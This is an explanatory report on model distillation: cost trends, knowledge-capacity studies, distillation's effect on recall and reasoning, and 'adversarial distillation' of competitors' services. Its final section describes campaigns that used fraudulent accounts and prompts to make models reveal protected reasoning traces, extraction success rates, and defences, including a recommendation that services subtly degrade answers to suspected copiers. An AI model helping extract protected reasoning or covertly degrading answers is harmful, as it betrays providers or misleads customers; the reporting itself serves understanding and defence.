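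Comparing the cost of whole tests matters because a cheaper model may use more tokens, as AISI's costs show. At list prices, 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a factor of 71. On tasks that both models always solved, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28, a factor of 45. DeepSeek's model therefore used roughly 1.6 times as many tokens, which cancelled part of the saving. But by the same calculation, the open model GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer tokens than Claude Opus 4.6.

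Prices also fall faster for models with higher scores. Among models in the top band on GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band. This is partly because nobody has yet tried to reduce the price of a capability when it first appears.

### How much of this is distillation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that distillation is the main explanation for the threefold yearly fall. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which then pass thresholds that used to require a larger model.

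A commenter objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain. A small model improves a great deal when a developer first distils a larger model into it, but after that it should improve only as fast as its teacher. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which one developer distils an older version of Claude Opus into a student with 100 billion parameters, and another distils the newer Opus 4.5 into a student with 40 billion. The two students might score the same, because the better teacher could make up for the smaller student. The cost of reaching that score would then keep falling as long as teachers keep improving.

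The reply shows that distillation can produce a continuing trend. It doesn't show that distillation is the main cause, because the methods that improved the teacher might have improved a small model directly. The table gives invented scores for a model of fixed size.

| Small model | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from the best current teacher | 50 | 65 |
| Trained without a teacher, if better methods drive progress | 40 | 55 |
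| Trained without a teacher, if better teachers drive progress | 40 | 42 |

Companies mostly release only the first kind of model, so outsiders see the rise from 50 to 65 in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to train models of the same size with and without a teacher, using each year's best methods. DeepSeek made one such comparison when it tested distillation against reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Distillation did much better, but a comparison from a single date can't show how much of the yearly trend comes from distillation.

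Some of the other causes can be estimated, including longer training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models use about 20 times the ratio that is most efficient for training. Under Busbridge and colleagues' law for ordinary training, a 10-billion-parameter model trained at the efficient ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has an error of 1.97. A model trained on 400 tokens per parameter reaches the same error with 3.7 billion parameters. A 20-fold increase in this ratio takes 2.6 years at the reported rate, so longer training reduces the parameters needed by a factor of about 1.45 a year.

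Longer training helps only up to a point. Under the same law, a model would need 2.1 billion parameters to reach that error even with unlimited text.

Another cause is better serving, which makes an unchanged model cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from something other than raw computation, such as better software or faster memory. Gundlach and colleagues' hardware adjustment would not remove this factor.

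Multiplying 1.45 by 1.77, the unrounded ratio, gives 2.6, most of the 3.2 that Byrnes attributes mainly to distillation. Ordinary causes could therefore explain much of the trend. This is only a rough check, because the figures are for different periods and the law doesn't cover the reasoning tests on which distilled students have gained most.

Architecture and data contribute too. Byrnes estimates that mixtures of experts made training two or three times more efficient. Nanochat, a recent model he discusses, matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold fall came from a factor of 6 from hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The fall is in the cost of training rather than inference, but it averages 2.5-fold a year, and his explanation doesn't mention a large teacher model.

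Distillation may therefore matter most for the newest capabilities, where prices fall fastest and long reasoning traces from a frontier model are most useful. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation and mixtures of experts as possible reasons why prices fall faster at high scores. Prices for hosting one unchanged open model would help test this, because they can fall only through changes in hardware, serving and profit margins. If the price of reaching a fixed score falls faster than those hosting prices, the difference must come from new models.

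### Whether high inference costs persist

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress brings a lasting burden of inference costs. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI summarises the argument and replies to it in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, so users have to pay for more tokens to get the benefit. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference at every use. He also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

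Denain accepts that new capabilities often require long outputs and are expensive at first, but disputes that they stay expensive. He estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the upper rate, a task that an AI system could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. He also considers the 10,000 figure unreliable, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and better algorithms may since have improved the returns.

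One of Denain's examples shows that cheaper reasoning doesn't always come from a smaller model. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same. The cost fell by a factor of about 3, while the number of tokens fell by a factor of almost 9, so GPT-5.2 must have cost about three times as much per token. The saving came from a more capable model that needed fewer tokens.

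Denain is also cautious about his own trend. He thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't do general agentic work, however well a developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may overstate the real one.

Denain's and Ord's positions mostly concern different buyers. The cost falls quickly for someone who needs the same task done every year, as Denain says, but not for someone who always wants the best available model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant price improved only about half as fast as scores overall. Ord's argument therefore holds at the frontier, even though each capability soon becomes cheap.

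### The argument that small models will converge on the frontier

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, argues that if large models gain less and less from extra compute, cheap models might eventually come so close to them that the difference stops mattering. The "meek" models are those with small compute budgets.

Busbridge and colleagues' law for ordinary training illustrates the argument. Each row of the table uses 100 times as much training compute as the row above. The last two rows go well beyond the sizes the researchers tested.

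| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted error | Improvement on the row above | Error above the minimum of 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.37 | | 1.15 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.97 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.70 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.53 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute has an error 0.41 higher than the leader's at the top of the table and 0.17 higher at the bottom. If both keep increasing their compute at the same rate, this gap shrinks towards zero. It eventually shrinks even if the leader's compute grows faster.

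The argument's weak point is its inference from error to capability. The last column shows that avoidable error falls at a steady rate of about 35% per row. Whether the models converge therefore depends on whether usefulness tracks the difference or the ratio between their errors.

On long tasks, the ratio matters more. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time is hard to tell apart from one that does so 99.9% of the time if the task is a single step. On a task of 100 steps that allows no mistakes, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. On 1,000 steps, the first almost never succeeds and the second succeeds 37% of the time. AISI's results fit this pattern, since the best open model was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attack.

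The argument also assumes that developers keep training models to predict the same kind of text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on new kinds of task, which the law doesn't describe. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign of convergence so far. Its highest score rose at about the same rate from late 2024 through the release of GPT-6 Astra, and open-weight models trailed the frontier by slightly longer on average in early 2026 than they did from 2023 to October 2025.

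## What small models fail to keep

Small models have caught up quickly on popular tests, but they still lag in their knowledge of rare facts, probably mainly because they can store less.

### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on invented facts. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and described them in varied English sentences. The details were random, so a model could learn them only by storing them. Because Allen-Zhu and Li knew how many bits of information the facts contained, they could calculate from each model's errors how many it had stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter.

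At that rate, a 10-billion-parameter model holds 20 billion bits. A birth date in the experiment has 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits. The other details in each biography take another 31 bits, so the model could store about 430 million biographies, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model could in principle hold all of it.

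Less favourable conditions reduce the total considerably.

| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | Bits in a 10-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 20 billion |
| The same, with weights stored at 8 bits | 2 | 20 billion |
| The same, with weights stored at 4 bits | 0.7 | 7 billion |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 10 billion |
| 100 exposures, with seven tokens of junk for each useful one | 0.05 | 0.5 billion |

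The last row is a reason for caution about web text, where a rare fact may appear only a few times among a lot of junk. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page's source, reduced the loss caused by junk from 20-fold to twofold.

Storing weights at 4 bits is also a poor way to save memory if the aim is to keep facts. By these figures, a 5-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes the same memory as a 10-billion-parameter model at 4 bits but holds 10 billion bits of knowledge, compared with 7 billion for the larger model. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one quantization method, though, and others may lose less.

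Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens and calculated how much shorter a description of the strings could be with the model's help. Their figure isn't directly comparable with Allen-Zhu and Li's, because a random string can only be repeated, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models could learn to answer questions about the people they had read about. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a related method with random labels and got about 0.8 bits. The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

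### Testing real models on rare facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) looked for the same limit in released models. He used AI agents to help write 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. The easiest are about well-known facts such as capital cities. The hardest are about when an obscure institution was founded, or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. The first version used 89 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A revised version uses 93 models and drops 89 faulty questions.

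In the revised version, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Size alone explains 91% of the variation between models, and release date explains almost none of it. The table shows how much scores rose each month among models of the same size.

| Test | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 0.82 |
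| MMLU, exam questions | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | 0.09 |

The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models. In a separate analysis of 100 models, scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law implies a rise of 1.29 points a month.

Small models can improve quickly at reasoning while their recall stays flat, because training can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact. A method for adding numbers works on every sum, and better training may find a shorter version of it. A university's founding year helps with only one question, and if it could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes about 9 bits however good the training is.

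In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found serious problems in the first version. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer. His paper stated that the score for a difficulty level could fall below zero, but his code raised every negative score to zero, which hid how often small models guess wrongly. Without this adjustment, the average score fell from 0.05 to −0.39 for models with under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion.

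The error squeezed all the models' scores into a narrow range, so small differences in score implied large differences in size. A model that scored 0.1 higher than another appeared 4.8 times as large, compared with 2.3 times after the correction. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. In one, the expected answer for the country containing Cape Simpson is "Greenland", although Alaska and Antarctica have Cape Simpsons too.

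Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust the lower figure either, because it changes so much with the scoring method. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision removes the penalty for wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters.

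The finding about release date held in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran. They adjusted for developer and model family, removed the open models that Li had used to set the difficulty levels, and scored with and without the floor at zero. They point out that the finding doesn't refute the densing law, which was never meant to cover rare facts.

A flat trend doesn't by itself prove that models have reached their storage limit. Developers may prefer to focus training on code and mathematics, which customers value more than obscure facts. Some newer models also decline to answer more often, which lowers their scores even if they know as much. The storage experiments give a separate reason to expect a limit.

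### Distillation favours reasoning over recall

A student's size sets how much it can store, but distillation also affects what it learns first. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. A student with 1 billion parameters, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained on another 60 billion with and without a teacher.

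Distillation improved the student's reasoning, but at every setting tested, the distilled student recalled fewer facts than a student trained on the text alone. Moderate distillation into an untrained student, using the same mixture of text, improved both reasoning and recall.

He et al. trace the difference to the teacher's confidence. Teachers predict the next token more confidently in mathematics and instructions than in general web text. Students also learn facts earlier when the teacher is more confident about them. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident and only 5% in the fifth where it was least confident. The remaining facts are therefore mostly ones in which the teacher has low confidence.

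Suppose the teacher gives the correct year only a 10% probability. Real text pushes the student towards 100%, but an equal mix of real text and distillation pushes it only towards 55%. He et al. measured a similar effect for the facts the teacher was least sure of, where distillation pushed the student towards the right answer about half as hard as ordinary training did.

The proposed remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it is most confident and trains on the real text everywhere else. The table shows average scores with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Later training means the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

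| Mid-training method | Reasoning after mid-training | Recall after mid-training | Reasoning after later training | Recall after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text only | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

The loss in recall is small compared with the gain in reasoning and nearly disappears after later training, so a developer would usually accept it. Model size affects factual recall far more than the choice between these methods does.

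For pretraining, Goyal and colleagues proposed almost the reverse of this remedy. Their method drops the teacher's probabilities where the teacher is most certain, to protect copying from context rather than the recall from the weights that concerned He and colleagues. When He and colleagues tried that method, it gave weaker reasoning than ordinary distillation and no better recall. Which tokens to distil seems to depend on the stage of training and the skill at risk.

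### A theorem on minimum width

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) proposes a limit that would apply to skills as well as facts. Features such as "this is French" correspond to directions in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. A model can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, because only a few features are active at once.

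If each feature is active a fraction p of the time, then

number of features a student can hold = width × 1 / (p × ln(1/p))

With p at 0.0076, each unit of width holds about 27 features. The theorem then states that the student's error can't fall below the combined importance of the features that don't fit. It makes three assumptions:

- the teacher's features are rarely active;
- the student keeps the most important features first;
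- the student's width is the main bottleneck.

Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on 48 configurations of a toy network, where its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the measured errors. They then applied it to a real teacher, Pythia-410M, which is 1,024 wide. Using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, they found about 28,700 features, so the formula gives a minimum width of 1,065. They distilled the teacher into five students with the same number of layers.

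| Student's width | Parameters | Features it can hold | Remaining error against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

Wider students did better, as the theorem predicts. But they also had more parameters, so almost any theory in which larger students learn more would predict the same order. The last row is a bigger problem, because a student with the teacher's own width and depth could copy it exactly, yet its error was still 44% of the narrowest student's. Sarkar and Deka attribute the remaining error to the architecture. Short training is a simpler explanation, since the students trained on only about 490 million tokens, or 1.2 per parameter for the widest. Training the narrowest student for a third longer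 lowered its error by only 2.8%, but a wider student might gain more.

The experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that no training method can help a student model narrower than the minimum width. It used only one small teacher model, and the extension from a single layer to a full language model is based on measurements and has not been proved.

Sarkar and Deka tested whether six broad concepts, such as French text, computer code and sport, were still recognisable from the students' internal states. Even in the narrowest student, the accuracy of recognising them changed by only 1.3 points on average. The missing information was spread over thousands of finer details. If larger models behave the same way, a student could look competent in every subject and still lack much of the detail.

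### Languages, long documents and long tasks

DeepSeek has published results for base models of three sizes, tested under the same conditions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares a newer model with Flash and Pro, which *DeepSeek-V4* introduced. The comparison is not between students and their teachers, but a student would face the same limits on storage.

| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
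| Total parameters | 284 billion | 552 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 49 billion |
| SimpleQA-Verified, short factual questions | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| MultiLoKo, local knowledge in many languages | 42.6 | 45.5 | 50.9 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 85.7 | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| LongBench-V2, long documents | 44.7 | 45.2 | 51.5 |
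| MMLU-Pro | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 57.4 | 61.1 | 64.5 |

V4.1-Flash matches or beats a model three times its size on exam questions and short programs, but trails it by 13 points on rare facts. DeepSeek counts 552 billion "backbone" parameters in the model, which also has a component called Engram that may add to its storage.

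The evidence on languages is mixed. Larger models did better on MultiLoKo, but it tests knowledge of local facts, so the result may again reflect how many facts a model stores. The smallest model scored highest on multilingual mathematics.

Long documents seem harder for smaller models, though written reasoning can make up for much of the difference. On CorpusQA, a test of questions about collections of up to a million tokens, the finished versions of Flash and Pro scored 15.5 and 35.6 without reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, they scored 60.5 and 62.0.

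V4-Flash initially trailed Pro on agent tasks, but after DeepSeek retrained it, Flash outscored the preview version of Pro. At maximum effort, the original Flash scored 56.9 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, against 67.9 for Pro. The gap was smaller on software repair, where they scored 79.0 and 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified. On a newer version of the command-line test, FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 82.7 for the retrained Flash, 72.1 for the preview version of Pro and 61.8 for the earlier Flash. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports the same order on a composite of nine tests, with scores of 50, 44 and 40.

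Most of Flash's weakness on these tasks therefore came from its training rather than its size. The larger model wasn't retrained in the same way, so these scores don't show how big the gap would be if both had been.

There is less direct evidence on unfamiliar tasks. Goyal and colleagues found that distilled pretraining can weaken a model's ability to learn from its context, which unfamiliar tasks require. Before its retraining, Flash also trailed Pro by 4 to 5 points on two tests that use a wide range of software tools. However, V4.1-Flash predicted DeepSeek's private documents, code and research material better than V4-Pro did. Those texts were unlikely to be in its training data, although newer public code may have helped.

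Small models can also be worse at judging what they don't know. The smallest models in Benjamin and Lawrence's study scored −0.39, meaning that wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 39 in every 100 questions. Error rates also depend on the type of question. Across the models Li tested, 37–47% of answers about founding years were wrong, compared with under 1% for capitals, because any plausible year looks like an answer. But this depends partly on training. Li found that later versions of Claude Opus declined to answer far more often than earlier ones, so a developer could also train a small model to be more cautious.

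### Whether search can supply the missing facts

A small model may not need to remember facts it can look up. Li cites earlier work in which documents supplied little-known facts that models failed to recall. Greenblatt found that models can use facts in the prompt more easily than facts in their weights when answering multi-step questions.

Looking things up takes extra computation, but often not much. Suppose V4-Flash reads a 5,000-token page to find one fact. By the 2N rule, this takes 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If Pro had memorized the fact, it could answer in 50 tokens, using about 5 × 10¹² FLOP. But Flash uses 7.2 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP than Pro on every other token, so it makes up the difference after about 1,800 tokens of other work.

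Deciding what to look for is harder. A model has to detect that it lacks a fact, write a query that finds it, and recognise the right answer among the results. If it manages each step 90% of the time, it succeeds 73% of the time. A question about the founding year of a named university already contains the search terms. But when a program fails because of a known fault in an obscure library, the model has to identify the library as a possible cause before it can search for the fault, and a model that has never learned that such faults exist may spend hours rewriting correct code.

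DeepSeek's results let us test the reply roughly.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified, from memory, maximum effort | 34.1 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp, finding information on the web, high effort | 53.5 | 80.4 | 26.9 |
| BrowseComp, maximum effort | 73.2 | 83.4 | 10.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions, without tools | 34.8 | 37.7 | 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.1 | 48.2 | 3.1 |

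Stored knowledge still mattered when both models could search, since Flash, the smaller one, continued to trail Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised both models' scores by about 10 points and left the gap unchanged. On BrowseComp, Flash at maximum effort scored about 10 points below Pro at maximum effort, and also below Pro at lower effort. More effort raised Flash's score by 20 points and Pro's by 3, so a small model can make up for some of its missing knowledge by searching longer, but this reduces the cost saving.

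These tests measure planning and persistence as well as knowledge, so missing facts may not explain the whole gap. Both models also came from the preview release, and Flash's later retraining may have narrowed the gap. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that letting a model search repeatedly worked better than fetching documents once, especially on complex questions, which fits the idea that much of the difficulty is in choosing the next query.

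Goyal and colleagues found that distillation can make a student worse at answering from a passage that contradicts its memory. A model that relies on search has to answer from such passages whenever its memory is out of date.

### Storing much and computing little

A mixture of experts is another way to keep the facts, because total parameters largely determine how much a model can store, while active parameters determine most of the computation per token.

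Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary model, although it used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Li similarly found that, among mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall and active parameters explained 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence caution that part of this difference arises because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters, but in other comparisons they found that a mixture with 600 billion total parameters recalled facts about as well as an ordinary model of that size.

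An ordinary student model with 20 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. So does a mixture-of-experts student with a trillion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rates, the ordinary student can hold 40 billion bits and the mixture about 1.5 trillion.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added experts to a model while holding its active parameters fixed, and found that memorisation kept improving but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that a model with experts of a given width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has, while a slightly wider dense model solves them easily.

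*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models using more experts per token reasoned better, even when their pretraining error was equal. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter and got worse with fewer. At that ratio, the trillion-parameter student would need about 20 trillion tokens, compared with 400 billion for the ordinary student.

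The mixture also needs far more memory, a terabyte at 8 bits per weight compared with 20 gigabytes for the ordinary student. A company that serves many requests at once can spread the weights over many chips and keep them all busy. Someone with a single gaming card can't, so a student that runs on that card has to do without the facts or look them up.

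## Copying a competitor's model through its public service

A company that distils its own model can use everything the model computes, but a competitor usually sees only what the online service returns. Many US developers now hide their models' reasoning traces to make copying harder. American companies and security agencies accuse several Chinese developers of collecting the outputs anyway, through millions of requests.

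The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, distinguishes authorized from "adversarial" distillation by whether the teacher model's owner has agreed to it. The training method can be the same in both cases.

### What each level of access allows

| What the owner makes available | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Use any of the methods described so far, adapt the teacher to the student, or simply run the teacher |
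| Probabilities | Train on soft targets, or score each token that the student writes |
| Full reasoning traces | Fine-tune on complete worked solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1's |
| Summaries of the reasoning | Fine-tune on an outline of each solution |
| Answers and actions only | Fine-tune on answers, written lessons or an agent's actions, or have the teacher grade the student's attempts |

Probabilities are most useful if the owner will calculate them for text the developer supplies. On-policy distillation needs this, so it wouldn't work with a service that gave probabilities only for its own answers. A developer without that access has to use reinforcement learning instead, which took ten times as many GPU-hours in Alibaba's comparison.

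A developer could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this is very inefficient. In the earlier example, the teacher gives "cat" a 30% chance of following "The child stroked the". Estimating that to within roughly 3 percentage points takes about 230 samples, and pretraining text contains trillions of such positions.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the US security think tank CNAS, lists four ways in which text alone is still useful: writing new training data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning existing data and grading a student model's work. Grading matters most for work that a simple program can't check. For example, it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has correctly converted a large codebase into another programming language.

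### Learning from actions and summaries

Hiding a teacher's reasoning doesn't stop a student model from learning how the teacher behaves. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning blank. They also trained each student on its own earlier writing, which kept it close to its original behaviour. When the researchers then let the students reason before acting, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

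Training a 4-billion-parameter student only on the actions of its teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, raised the student's success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. Kopiczko and colleagues then used a closed teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's service provides. The same student reached 48% on AppWorld and improved from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified.

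The rise from 18% to 35% is the clearest evidence of the effect of better access, because the teacher stayed the same. The 48% came from a different teacher, so it doesn't isolate that effect. The student also remained far from the frontier, scoring 28% on software repair, while MiMo-V2-Flash, a much larger model, scored 73.4%.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, argues that exact reasoning traces need special protection. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports the supporting experiment, in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning.

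Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that approximate traces improved a student's reasoning about as much as full hidden ones after the student had further reinforcement learning. The two results may differ because of the tasks or the amount of later training. If the second holds widely, hiding exact traces mainly makes copying more expensive.

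### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. Anthropic later made a similar accusation about Alibaba, which is included in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web version of an October 2026 report by SCSP, another US think tank.

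| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

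Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These claims come from a competitor with a commercial interest in the outcome. SCSP labels the counts "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts".

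The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student learned from them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 "by orders of magnitude", but on the figures it cites, a third would be 8 to 21 times as much.

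The companies' shares were also very unequal. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they totaled 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data it made for the models distilled from R1. MiniMax's share would be well over 100 billion tokens, enough to make a large difference in fine-tuning if the text was good.

Other companies have made similar claims. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first seen in early July, to make its models reveal protected reasoning. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its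 encryption or gained access to stored conversations. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the company linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

### Whether the defences work

Companies now combine account checks, monitoring for coordinated requests, and models and filters that are harder to trick into revealing their reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data attackers collect by 90% to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

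A student model may need only a few traces, so even a low success rate matters. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement in mathematics from 1,000 examples. Collecting that many traces would take about 1,850 attempts at the older model's rate and 500,000 at the newer one's, and the larger number is much easier to notice. But a company can test only the attacks it knows about, and Anthropic can't directly count data taken by people it failed to detect.

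The defences also affect honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. US agencies have recommended that companies subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

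### The US government's accusations and China's reply

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale copying of American models. He said the copies don't reproduce the models' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). By late July, Trump administration officials were threatening sanctions on Chinese companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said technology also offered a way to solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

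On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI, three US security agencies, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that such copying forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. It says this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

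In the advisory, the agencies also dispute the $5.6 million often cited as DeepSeek's training cost. According to The Next Web, they object that the figure leaves out the cost of data taken from other models. That is a fair objection to using the figure as the model's full cost, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed.

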